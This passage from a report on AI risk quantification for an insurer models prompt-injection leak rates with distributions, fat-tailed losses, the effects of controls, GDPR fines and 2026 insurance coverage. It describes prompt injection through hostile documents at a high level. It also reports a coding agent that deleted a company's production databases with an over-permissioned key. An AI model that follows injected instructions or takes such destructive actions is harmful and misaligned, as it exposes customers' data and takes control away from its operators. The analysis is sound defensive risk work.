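A single figure such as 0.5 per cent overstates what the insurer knows. It is close to Claude Opus 5's average in two of Anthropic's tests without safeguards, but the rate for the insurer's assistant could be much higher or lower. The Open Group's *O-RA Standard* for risk analysis has analysts choose a distribution for each estimate, which is a set of possible values with a probability for each.

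Suppose the insurer is 90 per cent sure that each input for prompt injection lies in these invented ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile documents a year | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| Share that the assistant follows | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Share of those reaching sensitive data | 10% | 20% | 40% |

Multiplying the three low values gives 0.005 events a year, and multiplying the three high values gives 8. Both results are unlikely, because all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. Analysts usually have a computer draw a random value from each range, multiply the values, and repeat this thousands of times. If the inputs are independent and follow a lognormal distribution, in which doubling a value is as likely as halving it, analysts can skip the simulation and calculate directly that the result has a 90 per cent probability of lying between about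 0.02 and 1.9 events a year.

The average of these possible results is 0.5 events a year, not 0.2. A frequency can be far above the middle value but can't fall below zero, so the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. At $1.5 million an event, the average loss is about $750,000 a year instead of $300,000. Multiplying best guesses can therefore understate a risk even if every guess is reasonable.

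The same method gives the probability that the ranking is right. If the share of pasted secrets that cause harm is between one in a million and one in 10,000, the average loss from them is about $160,000 a year, but there is roughly a one in five chance that the ranking is wrong and pasted secrets are the more expensive risk. A risk register that reports only the ranking omits that chance.

Ranges also show which inputs are worth measuring. The success rate accounts for about half the uncertainty in the frequency of prompt injection. If the insurer attacked its own assistant with realistic repair estimates and found that the success rate was 0.5 per cent, the frequency range would narrow to between 0.04 and 0.9 events a year.

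A company may misjudge the number of attempts it will face if it takes last year's count and adds the growth in reported AI incidents. Eling, an insurance researcher at the University of St. Gallen, found annual growth of 29.7 to 62.2 per cent in four databases, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He warned against treating these rates as estimates of loss, because they also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting.

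### The few very large losses

The loss per event needs a range too. The Open Group notes that most losses from information systems are small, with a remote chance of a very large one, so the distribution has a "fat tail". An average of $1.5 million could come from 100 leaks like these:

| Leaks out of 100 | Loss per leak | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | $250,000 | $20 million |
| 15 | $2 million | $30 million |
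| 5 | $20 million | $100 million |

Four in five leaks each cost a sixth of the average, while the worst five in a hundred account for two-thirds of the total cost. At 0.2 leaks a year, the insurer should expect a $20 million leak once a century, and has about a 10 per cent chance of one within ten years. This is another difficulty for the grid, because the same leak could belong in the second column, the third or far beyond it, depending on how much it ends up costing.

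A large insurer could absorb a $20 million loss that might bankrupt a small company with the same average loss. The insurer should therefore report two figures for each risk: the average yearly loss and the yearly loss it has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding. Because a few large leaks account for most of the average, the insurer should also find out what would cause a large leak. The most likely cause for the assistant is its permission to search the whole claims archive.

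### Which factor a control changes

The first calculation assumed that any sensitive data an attacker reached also left the company, which amounts to a fourth factor of 100 per cent. Blocking the assistant's outgoing channel reduces that factor but doesn't change how many hostile documents arrive or how often the model follows their instructions. If one route in ten remains open, such as an approved service that forwards data, as happened in EchoLeak, the factor falls to 10 per cent and the frequency drops from 0.2 to 0.02 leaks a year.

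The table compares this with other controls, again with invented effects:

| Control | Factor it changes | Leaks a year | Loss per leak | Average loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.2 | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| More resistant model | Share followed: 0.5% to 0.25% | 0.1 | $1.5 million | $150,000 |
| Blocked outgoing channel | Share that gets out: 100% to 10% | 0.02 | $1.5 million | $30,000 |
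| Access to one claim at a time | Loss per leak: $1.5 million to $50,000 | 0.2 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

The outgoing block saves $270,000 a year, so on these figures it is worth installing if it costs less than that per year, including the time handlers lose. Cox's criticism of grids also applies here. A grid might show the risk moving from red to yellow, but that doesn't help a company decide whether a control is worth $50,000 or $500,000.

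The saving applies only to data theft. Inflated claims that rely on a false summary don't need that channel, so they belong in a separate row with their own frequency and loss. If fraudsters can no longer steal files, some may switch to inflated claims, and the insurer would have to raise the frequency in that row.

### How published estimates differ

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scores the routes by which an attacker could steer the clinical advice of a medical assistant built on a language model, leak patients' records or block access to them. The routes for steering advice include prompt injection, mismanaged sessions and tampering with the model. The paper bases each score on the exploitability part of the CVSS ratings of known flaws in other products, which assumes that the assistant is about as easy to attack as those products were. The scores could help a company compare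 routes into one system, but they can't be used to estimate how often attacks will happen or how much they will cost.

IBM's survey, by contrast, gives an average cost but no frequency. If the insurer replaced its $1.5 million estimate with IBM's average of $5.89 million for breaches by prompt injection, its average loss would rise to about $1.2 million a year. IBM's average probably rests on few cases, so it is more useful for testing how much the result depends on the assumed cost than as the insurer's own estimate.

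The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI risks, estimated in a report that an AI catastrophe would cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). This scenario covers the whole economy, so a company can't use the figure to estimate its own risk without knowing how likely the catastrophe is and who would bear the loss.

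### The calculation for a renter and for a developer

A company that only rents a model can delete the extraction row. It should add one for stolen API keys, where the loss is the largest bill a thief can run up before a spending limit stops them. The prompt injection calculation stays the same, but the supplier may replace the model at any time, which could change the success rate. For secrets pasted into prompts, the company should count every supplier that handles the prompt, including those that a software vendor uses.

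For a model developer, extraction attempts are frequent, but the loss is hard to estimate. The developer would have to compare its expected sales with and without the copy, and a rival trained on its model's answers might have become nearly as good without them. The developer also keeps prompts from many customers, so a single breach could lead to thousands of claims. Because those claims wouldn't be independent, the calculation should treat them as one very large event. Prompt injection can affect the developer's own agents or its customers, whose losses reach the developer only through lawsuits, refunds and cancelled contracts. The estimate also needs an entry for text its model has memorised, since a court ruling on one work could apply to many others.

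### Legal duties that add to the loss

FAIR separates primary losses, which the event causes directly, from secondary losses, which arise when customers, regulators or others react to it. The 80 small leaks in the example might require only investigation and repairs, while the other 20 also involve a regulator or lawyers. A company can estimate separately how likely such a reaction is and what it would cost.

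In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) determines much of that reaction. Article 33 requires a company to notify the regulator of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The duty doesn't apply if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A supplier that processes data on the company's behalf must tell the company about a breach without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so a company should check which version is in force.

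The short deadline is a problem after a prompt injection. If the assistant sent out text from its context window, the insurer has to work out whose data that text contained, which may be impossible without a record of what the assistant read. Without one, the insurer may have to assume that the whole archive was exposed, which raises the cost of notification and the number of possible claimants. Neither a stolen AWS key that opened no personal data nor a false summary that only led to an inflated payment would trigger the duty.

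Article 83 of the GDPR caps fines for failures in security or notification at €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For violations of the basic principles of data protection, which include confidentiality, the cap is €20 million or 4 per cent, again whichever is higher. An insurer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €40 million or €80 million, depending on the violation. When setting a fine, regulators have to consider how serious the breach was, what kind of data it involved and what the company had done to prevent it. An estimate that used €80 million as the cost of every leak would therefore be useless. It is better to multiply the chance of a fine by a plausible amount, which would be higher for medical reports than for policy numbers.

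Contracts can shift part of the loss between companies. The insurer may owe compensation to a business partner whose documents leaked, while its contract with the model provider limits what it can recover. If that limit were one year's fees, say $200,000, the insurer would bear at least $1.3 million of a $1.5 million loss, even if the provider were entirely at fault. Responsibility is harder to establish when a developer, a vendor and a customer each control part of a system, which is why National Law Review's *Rogue AI* advises companies to examine who has promised to indemnify whom.

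Trade-secret law in both the EU and the United States protects information only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. An insurer that let staff paste its pricing rules into personal chatbot accounts could struggle to prove that it did. Its case would be stronger if staff used an approved service with a confidentiality clause.

The Open Group points out that a company loses a secret as soon as it is stolen, but the financial loss, if it occurs at all, builds up over a long time. The $3 million for the insurer's copied model could therefore be $10 million in lost profit multiplied by a 30 per cent chance that a competitor uses the copy successfully.

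### What insurance covered in 2026

Insurers treated AI losses differently from one another in 2026. Romanosky and Robinson, of the research institute RAND, examined policy forms that insurers had filed with American regulators. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes the three groups they found: insurers that exclude AI losses, insurers that expressly cover some of them, and a larger group whose policies don't mention AI. Customers of insurers in the last group may be covered, but a dispute is more likely.

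The exclusions mostly affect general liability policies. In January, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that 2,369 generative AI exclusions had been filed for such policies across 49 states by mid-year. Insurers may not yet have applied some of them to many customers.

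Cyber insurance is more relevant to a data leak. By contrast, leading cyber insurers added clauses confirming that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). In September, the London insurer Beazley launched a "clarifying endorsement" of this kind for its cyber product (Insurance Age, *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement*, 2026).

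Whether a cyber policy covers prompt injection may depend on the words "unauthorized access". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and uses this question as an example of contested wording. The fraudster with the repair estimate never logs in to the insurer's systems. The assistant opens the files with its own valid access, so a cyber insurer could argue that there was no unauthorized access. The policyholder could answer that an outsider deliberately caused the disclosure.

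Losses from an agent's own mistake are harder to claim on insurance because there is no attacker. In April 2026, a coding agent used a valid key with too many permissions to delete the production databases of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. The chief executive of Armilla, which sells AI insurance, told Reuters that such cases were harder than those with a conventional attacker (*As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*).

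Leung and colleagues coded insurers' public claims about what they cover, but did not code what insurers have paid. They warn that contracts may cover less than the marketing suggests. For systems that combine private data, untrusted text and an outgoing channel, they argue that controls should come before insurance. An insurer might therefore ask about the same outgoing channel that the worked example blocked.

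Some new insurance policies explicitly cover AI losses. Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized American businesses, due on 1 January 2027, may pay for data exposed by AI systems, misdirected transactions and charges run up through stolen AI access, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The definitions in such policies are still worth checking. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, so a company that switches models during the year could lose its cover.

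Developers find it harder to get enough insurance. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens of billions or more. One reason is that insurance depends on most customers not claiming at once, and a fault in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of companies together.

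According to AIUC's report, more than 90 per cent of insurers' AI exposure is in conventional policies that don't mention AI, and it is largely unpriced. Some people in the industry told the Financial Times that such warnings were overblown and helped to sell new products. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, also expect the worries to prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already cover much AI liability and specialised cover should grow as cyber insurance did. They may be right in the long run, but a company about to renew its policy still has to find out what the policy covers.

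A low limit on AI claims can make a policy worth much less than it appears. Infosecurity Magazine describes a $5 million cyber programme that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. Suppose the insurer in the worked example buys this cover and pays the first $250,000 of each loss itself. Of its 100 possible leaks, the policy would pay nothing for the 80 small ones and $500,000 for each of the other 20. At 0.2 leaks a year, it would pay an average of $20,000 a year towards average annual losses of $300,000. If the full $5 million were available for AI claims, it would pay about $102,000 a year, but the company would still have to cover $15 million of a $20 million leak itself.
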